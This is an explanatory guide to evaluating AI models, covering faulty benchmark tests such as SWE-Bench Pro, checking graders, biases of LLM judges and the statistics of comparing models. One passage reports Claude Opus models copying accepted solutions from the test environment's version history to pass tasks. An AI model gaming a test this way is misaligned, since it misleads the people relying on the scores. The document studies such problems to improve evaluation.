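Error rates can be far higher than that, even on well-known benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro, maintained by the data company Scale AI, is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified and also grades solutions with program tests. In May 2026 the start-up Datacurve audited 30 of its tasks, VentureBeat reported. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and an LLM judge assessed whether each attempt solved the problem. The tests and the judge disagreed on about 32 percent of attempts. The tests failed solutions that the judge rated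 correct in 24 percent of attempts, and passed solutions that it rated wrong in 8.5 percent.

VentureBeat presents those two figures as the shares of correct solutions rejected and wrong solutions accepted, which would make them *r* and *w*. That can't be right, because the overall error rate would then have to lie between 8.5 and 24 percent. They must be shares of all attempts, so they can't be used as *r* and *w* in the formula.

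In a similar audit by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra made three attempts at each of 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and GPT-6 Astra judged the results. The tests rejected 32.5 percent of the solutions the judge rated correct and accepted 40 percent of those it rated wrong. With those error rates, a model that solves 70 percent of tasks would score 59.25 percent and one that solves 60 percent would score 56.5 percent, so a 10-point lead would shrink to 2.75 points. The errors didn't show in the average score because the two kinds almost cancelled out. The tests passed 82 of the 150 attempts, and the judge rated 80 correct.

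Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault, since it builds training data for coding models and published the audit to launch a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve found that DeepSWE's tests disagreed with the judge on only 1.4 percent of attempts, while Lu and colleagues found disagreement on 20.7 percent, mostly wrong solutions that had passed. The two audits used different samples, solvers and judges, and Lu and colleagues also have a benchmark to promote, so the true rate may lie somewhere between. In the written version of his conference talk for Datacurve, *DeepSWE* (2026), James Shi notes that the company's later technical report measures disagreement between the tests and the judge, not true error, so any mistake by the judge counts against the tests.

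OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent of the public tasks. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks this closely, so more may be broken.

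Some of the faulty tests were too strict. In one case from Datacurve's audit, the tests loaded a private helper function that existed only in the original author's solution, so a correct solution without that function failed. Other tests covered too little, so incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI's engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1 percent, so audits that rely on a model may miss many weak tests. The remaining faults were in the prompts, which either left out requirements that the tests enforced or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

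Scale AI had tried to prevent such mismatches by having experts write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. On September 22 it released a second version with 642 validated public tasks, according to the software vendor Morph. That is only 89 fewer than before, so Scale presumably either repaired many of the tasks that OpenAI had called broken or considered them sound.

### Testing the tests

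SessionFarmer checks its tests before using them. An AI agent that knows the reference solution writes up to five deliberately broken versions of it, each violating exactly one requirement. A second agent writes the tests without seeing these versions. The reference solution must pass the tests three times, and the original code and every broken version must fail them. The first drafts of the tests missed 271 of 1,307 broken versions.

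One task concerned a server with a list of permitted internet addresses. An empty list should let everyone in, and a list containing only address ranges should keep outsiders out. The broken version let everyone in whenever the list lacked either single addresses or ranges. The first tests used only lists with both, so they missed the fault. When tests miss a fault, the test writer is told which requirement the broken version violates, what triggers the fault and what goes wrong. It never sees the code, so it has to test the behaviour instead of looking for particular lines. The second draft of the tests caught the fault.

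Broken solutions show whether the tests catch bad work. A model that has never seen the reference solution then attempts the task from the written statement, to check whether the tests also accept good work that looks unfamiliar. The test writer decides whether the attempt meets the requirements and compares that decision with the test results. If they differ, the test writer rewrites the tests and repeats all the earlier checks.

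Lu and colleagues measured the benefit on 30 tasks whose tests had changed in this process. They used 87 attempts by each of two models and treated GPT-6 Astra's verdicts as correct. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Balanced accuracy rose by 8.9 points to 70.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra's solutions, and by 7.2 points to 60.5 percent for GPT-5.5's.

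The gain came from rejecting fewer correct solutions. For Terra, the share rejected fell from 68 to 34 percent, but the share of wrong solutions accepted rose from 8.1 to 24.3 percent. The factor 1 − *r* − *w* rose from 0.24 to 0.42, so a true lead of 10 points would have shown up as 2.4 points before and 4.2 after. These tasks were ones whose first tests were faulty, so the tests for the full set are probably better. Writing tests this way also used 6.4 times as many tokens as writing a single draft.

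The shop can quickly check its grader by hand. An engineer writes ten bad replies, such as one that promises a refund without issuing it, and checks that the grader rejects them all. A colleague who hasn't seen the reference answers then handles a few of the same requests, and the grader should accept that work.

### Errors that favour one model

The formula for the shrinking gap assumes that the grader has the same error rates for both models, but the audit of SessionFarmer's refined tests found different rates for Terra and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra rated 50 of Terra's 87 attempts correct and 47 of GPT-5.5's, while the tests passed 42 and 36. Terra's lead grew from three attempts to six, mainly because the tests rejected 34 percent of Terra's correct solutions and 49 percent of GPT-5.5's. A difference of three attempts could easily be luck, but a grader whose error rates differ this much between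 models could also make a slightly worse model score higher.

Suppose model A resolves 40 percent of the shop's disputes and model B resolves 60 percent. The judge accepts 95 percent of good replies from either model. But A's bad replies are long and polished, and the judge accepts 60 percent of them, compared with 20 percent of B's bad replies. A scores 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74 percent, and B scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 20 = 65 percent. A scores 9 points higher than B, although its true resolution rate is 20 points lower.

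Program tests can favour one model too. Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's test environments contained each project's full version history, including the accepted solution. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied that solution on more than 12 percent of the reviewed attempts, which accounted for about 25 percent of Opus 4.6's passes and 18 percent of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. A copied solution passes every test, so if Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had each passed 50 tasks, Opus would have solved only about 41 of them itself.

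### Checking an LLM judge against people

Model judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or a style like their own. Before relying on a judge for disputes, the shop should compare the judge's verdicts with those of staff. Suppose staff label 100 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, with the following results.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff call it good** | 76 | 4 | 80 |
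| **Staff call it bad** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The judge agrees with staff on 84 replies, which sounds good until one notices that a judge that accepted everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, allows for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two graders judged independently, each accepting at its actual rate. Both would accept 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4 percent of the time and both would reject 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4 percent of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.728. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

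Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad replies as well as on the judge. If 95 of every 100 replies were good and the judge made errors at the same rates, raw agreement would rise to 92 percent and kappa would fall to 0.30. The error rates are more useful than kappa for comparing models. This judge rejects 4 of 80 good replies, so *r* is 5 percent, and accepts 12 of 20 bad ones, so *w* is 60 percent, which makes the factor 1 − *r* − *w* only 0.35.

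Statisticians call that factor Youden's *J*. Collot and colleagues (2026) recommend it for choosing between judges because it doesn't change with the share of good answers. Fiedler (2026) agrees in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

Staff may also disagree about labels. Meta's two annotators agreed on only 70 percent of test pairs before discussing them. The shop should have two people label each reply separately, because a model judge is unlikely to agree with staff more often than staff agree with each other.

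### Correcting a judged score

If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can run the formula backwards:

corrected rate = (measured rate − *w*) / (1 − *r* − *w*)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge makes errors at the rates in the table for both models, and scores A at 74 percent and B at 81 percent on disputes. The corrected rates are (74 − 60) / 0.35 = 40 percent and (81 − 60) / 0.35 = 60 percent, so the 7-point gap in the judge's scores corresponds to a true gap of 20 points.

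Dividing by 0.35 also magnifies chance variation. One dispute changes the measured rate by 1.7 points and the corrected rate by 4.8. The judge's error rates are uncertain too. If the judge had accepted 10 of the 20 bad replies instead of 12, the same measured scores would give corrected rates of 53 percent for A and 69 percent for B.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived a confidence interval that accounts for both random variation in the test tasks and uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. They tested it with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Correcting for the judge's errors made the estimated win rates more accurate for all six models, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 95 to 99 percent of the time. But the intervals were 18 to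 27 percentage points wide, so they would distinguish only models whose win rates were far apart.

Human labels might be more useful for grading answers directly than for correcting the judge's errors. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones, and about 200 human labels narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 points. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, so the interval can extend only upward. If half the answers were correct, their formula would give an interval about 18 points wide with 200 labels, even if the judge graded unlimited answers. If people graded 200 answers directly, the interval would be about 14 points wide.

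Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to be worth using. If it is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, it has to be right at least 85 percent of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough. The calculation assumes a practically unlimited supply of answers, but the shop has only 120 replies to disputes. For a single choice between A and B, staff should grade all 120 themselves.

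A judge saves more labelling if the shop can label replies once and reuse the estimated error rates for every new model. Lee and colleagues favour the correction above partly because it still works when the new model gets more or fewer answers right than the old one. But the judge's error rates have to stay the same from model to model. Fiedler, who works at the job site Indeed, tested this by having Mistral Large judge the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which has known answers. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma.

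| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one shared set of labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the mistake more than twice as large. Separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The last method, PPI++, starts with human grades for a sample of each model's answers and adjusts them according to whether the judge scores the full set higher or lower than the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the result rests mostly on the human grades. PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, although it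 overstated the lead.

On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models looked similar enough to use one correction for both. The true difference was 0.3 points in Gemma's favour, but the raw scores put Qwen ahead by 4.6 points and the shared correction put it ahead by 8.9. A close result can therefore be wrong even when the error rates look similar. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion when *J* is low or differs between models. Two subjects and two small models are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen, but a team comparing two candidates can label some of each one's replies to check for a reversal in its own comparison.

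### Sending doubtful cases to people

When the shop uses a judge, staff should grade the replies it is least reliable on. The engineers can run the judge three times on each reply and send staff any reply where the verdicts differ. They can also send replies where the judge and a program disagree, such as when the judge accepts a promise of a refund but the database shows no payment. In its audit, OpenAI similarly escalated a task when the reviewers disagreed or had little confidence in their labels.

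Unanimous verdicts need checking too, because a judge can make the same mistake three times. Besides the doubtful replies, staff should grade a random sample of each model's replies that received unanimous verdicts, both accepted and rejected, to estimate how often the judge is wrong about them. Any correction to the unanimous verdicts should use error rates from that sample, since the doubtful replies are harder than average and would overstate the judge's error rate.

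## Blind side-by-side comparison of two models

Marking replies one at a time can't separate two good ones. If models A and B both resolve a customer's dispute correctly, both pass, even if A's reply is clear and B's takes four paragraphs to reach the refund. A blind pairwise comparison can reveal this difference. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one without knowing which model wrote which. The method needs care because raters also respond to things that have little to do with quality, such as which answer comes first.

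### The protocol

Suppose the shop's engineers want two members of staff to compare the models' replies to the 60 disputes. They would work through these steps.

1. Write the question before anyone sees an answer. "Which reply would you rather send under our policies?" and "Which reply is friendlier?" can have different winners, and a team that picks the question afterwards may pick the one its favourite wins. The instructions should also rank the criteria. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences, tell raters to call an answer "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake.
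2. Give both models the same request, policies and copy of the order records. Otherwise the better-informed model may look like the better model.
3. Fix the settings in advance, including each model's instructions and length limit, and keep the first reply each model writes. This stops the engineers from rerunning a model until it does well.
4. Replace the models' names with neutral labels, so that nobody favours the expensive one. A reply may still give its maker away. The public site Chatbot Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).
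5. Balance the order. Each dispute goes to both raters, one with A's reply first and the other with B's first, and each rater sees B first in 30 of the 60. This cancels any habit of favouring the first or second reply.
6. Show both replies in the same layout, so that headings and bullet points don't decide the vote.
7. Allow ties. A rater who has to choose between two equal replies can only guess, and the guess may depend on position.
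8. Have the raters vote separately, and reveal the names only after the last vote. One person's taste then counts for less, and nobody can adjust their votes to the running score.

Even a single rater's preferences can change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. They chose the same answer 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it slightly better, which is not far above chance.

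### The effect of order

The two raters produce 120 comparisons. Suppose B wins 42 of the 60 in which its reply comes first (70 percent) and 30 of the 60 in which it comes second (50 percent). The balanced estimate is the average, 60 percent. If the engineers had always put B first, they would have reported a win rate of 70 percent, and if they had always put it second, 50 percent. Tossing a coin to decide the order of each comparison is less reliable than an exact split. If B came first in 72 of the 120, its expected win rate would be 62 percent.

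People seem to be less sensitive to order than LLM judges. In the data used in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where answers appeared in random order, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 percent of the time. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared four models blind, and GPT-4o then simulated the same people in a copy of the experiment. The simulated raters had much larger position biases than the real ones.

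LLM judges also differ widely in how much the order of the answers affects them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts, showing each pair in both orders. With no order effect, the answer shown first would win half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 0.2 points from half, and Qwen 3 8B's was 19.2 points from half. Yet Qwen's verdicts barely changed when it judged the same pairs again in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Running a judge three times, as the shop does to find doubtful cases, would therefore not reveal an order effect.

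A judge can also choose the first and second positions about equally often overall and still let order decide many of its verdicts. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and had four LLM judges compare the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs. With the summaries placed above the article, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 11.3 percent of pairs, and whichever came second on 12.3 percent. Order therefore decided its verdict on nearly a quarter of pairs, although it chose each position about half the time overall.

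The position the judge favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary about 76 percent of the time when the article came before the summaries, and about 41 percent when it came after them. The task matters too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second answer in both orders on 83 percent of the pairs that order affected. The shop can't look up its judge's order bias and would have to measure it with its own prompt and replies.

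The usual correction for order effects is to run the judge twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Arize, a company that sells evaluation software, does this in its *Pairwise Evaluator* recipe. This removes the order effect from each comparison but loses information. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how often five judges agreed with people before and after several corrections. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, running both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 63.5 to 68.2 percent and helped the other four judges by three points or less. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks attractive, it lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4 to 62.3 percent because correct verdicts became ties.

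Soumik counted a tie as an error whenever people had a favourite. When comparing two models, a tie gives each side half a point, so unnecessary ties shrink the leader's margin but don't reverse it. The safest correction in the study was to make the judge analyse both answers step by step before choosing. This never lowered agreement on either benchmark, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 74 to 87 percent on LLMBar. Combining it with a scoring guide and swapping the order of the answers gave the best results on MT-Bench, 71 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's agreement on LLMBar by 13 points.

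Zarei and colleagues found that letting judges answer "equal" made their verdicts more consistent between the two orders when the judges also wrote an assessment of each criterion first. Together the two changes cut disagreement by 44 to 65 percent. When the judges gave only one overall verdict, the "equal" option increased the share of pairs whose verdicts differed between orders in six of eight settings, often because a judge said "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. With both changes, the judges called more than half the pairs equal in both orders and picked the same winner twice on only 9 to 29 percent, so a team would need many more tasks to get the same number of decisions. The study had no human verdicts, so the more consistent judges may not be more accurate.

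### Length, layout and style

Neutral labels hide a model's name but not its writing style. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being people's favourite by 1.57. At that rate, a reply 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 61 percent of the time, the same advantage B had in the example. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since a longer reply can hold more useful detail. But in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), length shifted people's votes on research answers by 21.4 points, while the study's measure of content had no significant effect.

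The evidence on whether LLM judges favour longer answers is mixed. In the study of Guardian summaries, the longer summary won 74 percent of decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. One likely reason for the difference is that the summaries were nearly paraphrases of one another, which left the judge little besides length to compare, while MT-Bench answers differ more in quality. Soumik separated length from content by padding answers with elaboration that added no facts. Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models favoured the padded versions, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones.

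Layout had a stronger effect. Soumik showed judges the same content as plain prose and in markdown, the code that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. On 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time and two people chose it 57 percent. Two raters and 30 pairs are a small sample, but a gap of up to 40 points is hard to attribute to chance. The shop should strip the markup from both replies, or show both exactly as its chat window would.

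Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of summaries by setting a target, counting the words with a program and sending each summary back for revision until it fitted. The revisions were needed because only 7 percent of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts came within 10 percent of the target. With lengths nearly equal, the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74 to 57 percent. The shop should be wary of revising replies this way, because customers will receive whatever the model writes. It can put the same length limit in both models' instructions and judge the replies unedited, since a model that ignores the limit in the test would also ignore it in use.

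Raters may also recognise which model wrote a reply. *InterPol* (2026) cites work in which simple word statistics identified the model that wrote an answer with high accuracy. A staff member who has used model A for a year may know the phrases it often uses, and an LLM judge may be even better at recognising the writer. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 tried to name the writers of anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference and was right 55.5 percent of the time, excluding refusals and invalid replies. The engineers can test the blinding by having each rater guess, after the last vote, which model wrote which reply. If the guesses are right far more than half the time, the raters were not really blind.

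### Judges that favour their own models

An LLM judge that recognises its own writing might prefer it. Measuring this preference is difficult because a strong model often writes the better answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models and had two other models score them. They kept pairs whose scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, and showed each model its own answer beside another model's in both orders. They then took the rate at which the model picked its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer when neither was its own.

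Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3 percent, against a baseline of 42.2 percent. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three showed no clear preference. The bias fell by 31.5 percent on average when the judges chose a winner on each of five criteria and the majority decided the result. The method depends on the two scoring models correctly identifying equally good answers, and their classification matched human judgments on 79.8 percent of deliberately difficult pairs.

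Other results conflict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points for the judge's own or a related model in nine of twelve combinations. The largest was GPT-5's preference for answers by the much older GPT-4. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable advantage for a judge's own model, and suggests that language models favor text written by language models in general. It also found that the order of the answers decided the verdict on a median of 40 percent of items. The shop doesn't have to settle the dispute, because it can use a judge from a company that makes neither A nor B at no extra cost.

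### Turning win rates into strengths

With only two models, the balanced win rate says all there is to say. With three or more, win rates become hard to compare, because 60 percent against a weak model means less than 60 percent against a strong one. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each model one strength and predicts every pairing from the differences:

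P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' strengths. Equal strengths give a 50 percent win rate. The strength gap for a win rate *P* is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), so B's 60 percent gives ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, expresses this gap in different units, where 400 points means odds of ten to one. B's lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4), or about 70 Elo points. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side.

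Suppose the shop adds a third candidate, C, which beats B in 60 percent of comparisons. The gaps add up, so C is 0.81 ahead of A, and the model predicts that C would beat A in 69 percent of comparisons. Ten candidates form 45 pairs but have only nine independent gaps between them, so a team can rank them without running every pairing.

The same formula can also account for order. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant *k* for coming first and a term *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ), where *x* marks whether an answer is elaborate and *c* is how much the judge favors elaboration. Without the elaboration term, B's win rates of 70 percent when shown first and 50 percent when shown second give *k* = 0.42 and a strength gap of 0.42. That gap corresponds to a 60.4 percent win rate, almost the same as the simple average. The order effect and the strength gap can be estimated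 separately because each reply appears in both positions.

This doesn't work for length. Suppose the analyst raises the strength of every elaborate answer by 0.5 and lowers *c*, the judge's bias toward such answers, by 0.5. Every predicted win rate stays the same, so the comparisons can't show whether the judge likes long answers or the long answers are better. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real judges, and 26 times as many comparisons added no information about *c*. A statistical "length correction" therefore assumes that length is unrelated to quality. That assumption helped where the extra words were empty. But on SummEval, a set of summaries in which people tended to score longer ones higher, it lowered the share of the best summaries the method found from 52 to 43 percent. The analyst can estimate *c* by showing the judge short and long versions of the same content, or by using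 some trusted human verdicts.

Bradley–Terry also fails when preferences run in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time. No set of strengths can reproduce this, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains with rock-paper-scissors. If the shop runs each pairing equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three equal strengths, although every pairing has a winner. If the shop skips the pairing of A and C, Bradley–Terry predicts that A would beat C 69 percent of the time, when A would lose 60 percent of the time.

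A group's preferences can form a circle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one staff member ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Estimates of how often an LLM judge's choices form circles vary. Zarei and colleagues found circles in at most 1.7 percent of the triples for which a judge's choices stayed the same after the swap, but fewer than half the triples qualified. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) recorded 10.8 percent for a small Llama 3 model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that, for every model and dataset it tested, LLM choices were more circular than random noise around a single ranking would produce.

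A team with several candidates should run the pairings that matter and compare the results with the ranking model's predictions. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) offers a formal test. If the results and predictions clearly disagree, the overall ranking is unreliable, and the team would do better to compare each candidate directly with the one it would otherwise use.

### Preference and correctness

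Choosing between two answers is often easier than scoring one. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of 47 languages, LLM judges that saw both answers consistently predicted people's preferences better than judges that scored each answer alone, with gains of up to 18 percent. People also notice more when they compare answers side by side. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants who rated notes sentence by sentence agreed equally often with those written by a person and those written by an AI system. When asked to choose between them, 43.9 percent preferred the AI's notes, 23.4 percent preferred the person's, and the rest had no preference.

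That study attributes the AI's lead to style and structure, which can sway judges in side-by-side comparisons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* added distracting features to answers and found that they reversed 35 percent of LLM judges' choices between two answers, but only 9 percent of the preferences implied by separate scores. But according to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), an LLM judge's score can depend on the order in which the scoring guide lists the options. Side-by-side comparison also can't show whether either answer is good enough to send.

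Raters are most likely to prefer an incorrect answer when they can't check the facts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations, of which 12 contained factual claims. Nine of those 12 had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Flattery can also lead raters to prefer a less accurate answer. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, each extra point of sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) on a ten-point scale raised ratings by 2.25 points out of 100 when answers were the same length. A model used as a judge may also predict preferences well but be poor at spotting errors. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which records which answer is correct.

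The shop's refunds show how to separate correctness from preference. A handled 42 of the 60 correctly and B handled 45. Suppose both were right on 33, only A on 9, only B on 12, and neither on 6. Staff who read only the text might prefer A's warm promise of a refund that it never issued. The engineers should let the database check decide the 21 cases in which only one model was right, and use preferences only for the 33 in which both were, since in the other six even the preferred reply is wrong. If staff prefer A's replies in 20 of the 33, then A writes more pleasantly and B is correct slightly more often, and the shop has to decide which it values more.

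Preference is the right measure for some questions. The coding study *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) told its raters not to judge by correctness, because it measured which answer suited a particular kind of user. The shop could also use preference to choose a tone, once it knows that both models follow its policies.

### Blind tests in practice

Liip, which builds chatbots for other organisations, has added a blind test to its administration software. A team runs its evaluation set through two configurations, such as an old and a new prompt. Evaluators see one question at a time with two answers marked A and B, and the software shuffles the order differently for each evaluator. Evaluators rate each answer good, neutral or bad and can add a comment. The results page gives average scores, win rates and the agreement between evaluators. Colleagues and clients can take part through a link without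 an administrator's account.

Rating each answer separately shows when both are bad, which a simple choice between them does not. But two answers rated good tie even if one is clearly better, so a three-level scale may miss small differences. Liip takes low agreement between evaluators to mean that the configurations are close and that cost or speed can decide. That is often reasonable, but evaluators also disagree when one wants short answers and another wants thorough ones. Their comments should show which explanation applies.

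Other teams use an LLM judge. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, replayed airline support conversations that Kimi K2 had handled and used each of Kimi's replies as a separate test case for rival models. A judge compared the new reply with the original in both orders, and the company averaged the scores. In the one example it published in full, the judge strongly preferred the second answer in one order and called a tie in the other. Kimi came out best, with GPT-OSS-120b winning 44.4 percent against it. The judge was a later version of Kimi, so self-preference could have contributed, although Kimi also led the same models on the airline tasks of τ-bench. The rivals also had to continue conversations that Kimi had steered.

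LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* describes a similar test on live requests. LiteLLM makes software that passes an application's requests to different models, and its router sends the easier ones to cheaper models. In this shadow test, the software copies a sample of requests to the router, and an LLM judge compares the router's replies with the current model's, with the replies labeled at random. Lo reports in *Shadow Evaluations* that on LiteLLM's own traffic the router "matched or beat" the current model in 88.1 percent of 143 comparisons, and that the judging cost $1.55.

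The headline figure of 88.1 percent counts ties as successes. The judge preferred the current model in 17 comparisons, and the other 126 were ties or wins for the router. The router would have won 36 comparisons if 90 were ties, but only six if 120 were, fewer than its 17 losses. The headline figure would be the same either way, so a team that runs such a test should look at wins, losses and ties separately. Ties have some value here, since an equal answer from a cheaper model saves money, but a judge that called everything a tie would give the router a perfect score.

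LiteLLM's default judge, Claude Sonnet 5, is also one of the models in its example router, so it may sometimes grade its own replies. A team can choose a different judge. LiteLLM has since added an optional grade from 1 to 5 for each reply, based on criteria the team writes, because a poor reply can win against a worse one.

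## How many tasks it takes to separate models

On the shop's 200 tasks, model A passes 138 and model B passes 149. Another 200 requests from the same records would have given slightly different totals, and might have put A ahead. The engineers need to know how much of B's lead of 5.5 percentage points could be luck in the choice of tasks before they act on it.

### The error in one score

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it tends to land from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a solve rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is

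standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Model A's standard error is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 200) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is called a 95 percent interval because ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. A's interval runs from 62.6 to 75.4 percent and B's from 68.5 to 80.5. Since *n* is under a square root, the shop would need four times as many tasks, or 800, to halve the standard error.

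The formula covers only random sampling error. It assumes the grader's marks are correct and the tasks are a random sample of the work, so a set that leaves out the old assistant's failures can have a small standard error and still give badly wrong results.

If A and B had answered separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of B's lead would be √(3.3² + 3.1²), or 4.5 points, and the interval for the lead would run from −3.3 to 14.3. But both models answered the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison.

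### Only the disagreements count

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 117 | 21 |
| **A fails** | 32 | 30 |

The 117 tasks that both models pass and the 30 that both fail don't help show which model is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, therefore treats the number of tasks with different outcomes as the real sample size. By that count, the shop has a sample of 53 tasks rather than 200.

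Let *d* be the share of tasks with different outcomes, here 53/200 = 0.265, and *g* the lead, here 0.055. The standard error of the lead is

standard error = √((*d* − *g*²) / *n*)

This comes to 3.6 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from −1.6 to 12.6. It is narrower than before but still includes zero, so the shop can't rule out that the two models are equally good.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, addresses the same question using only the 53 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and 53 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 32 to 21 about 17 percent of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time, so B would have needed to win at least 35 of the 53.

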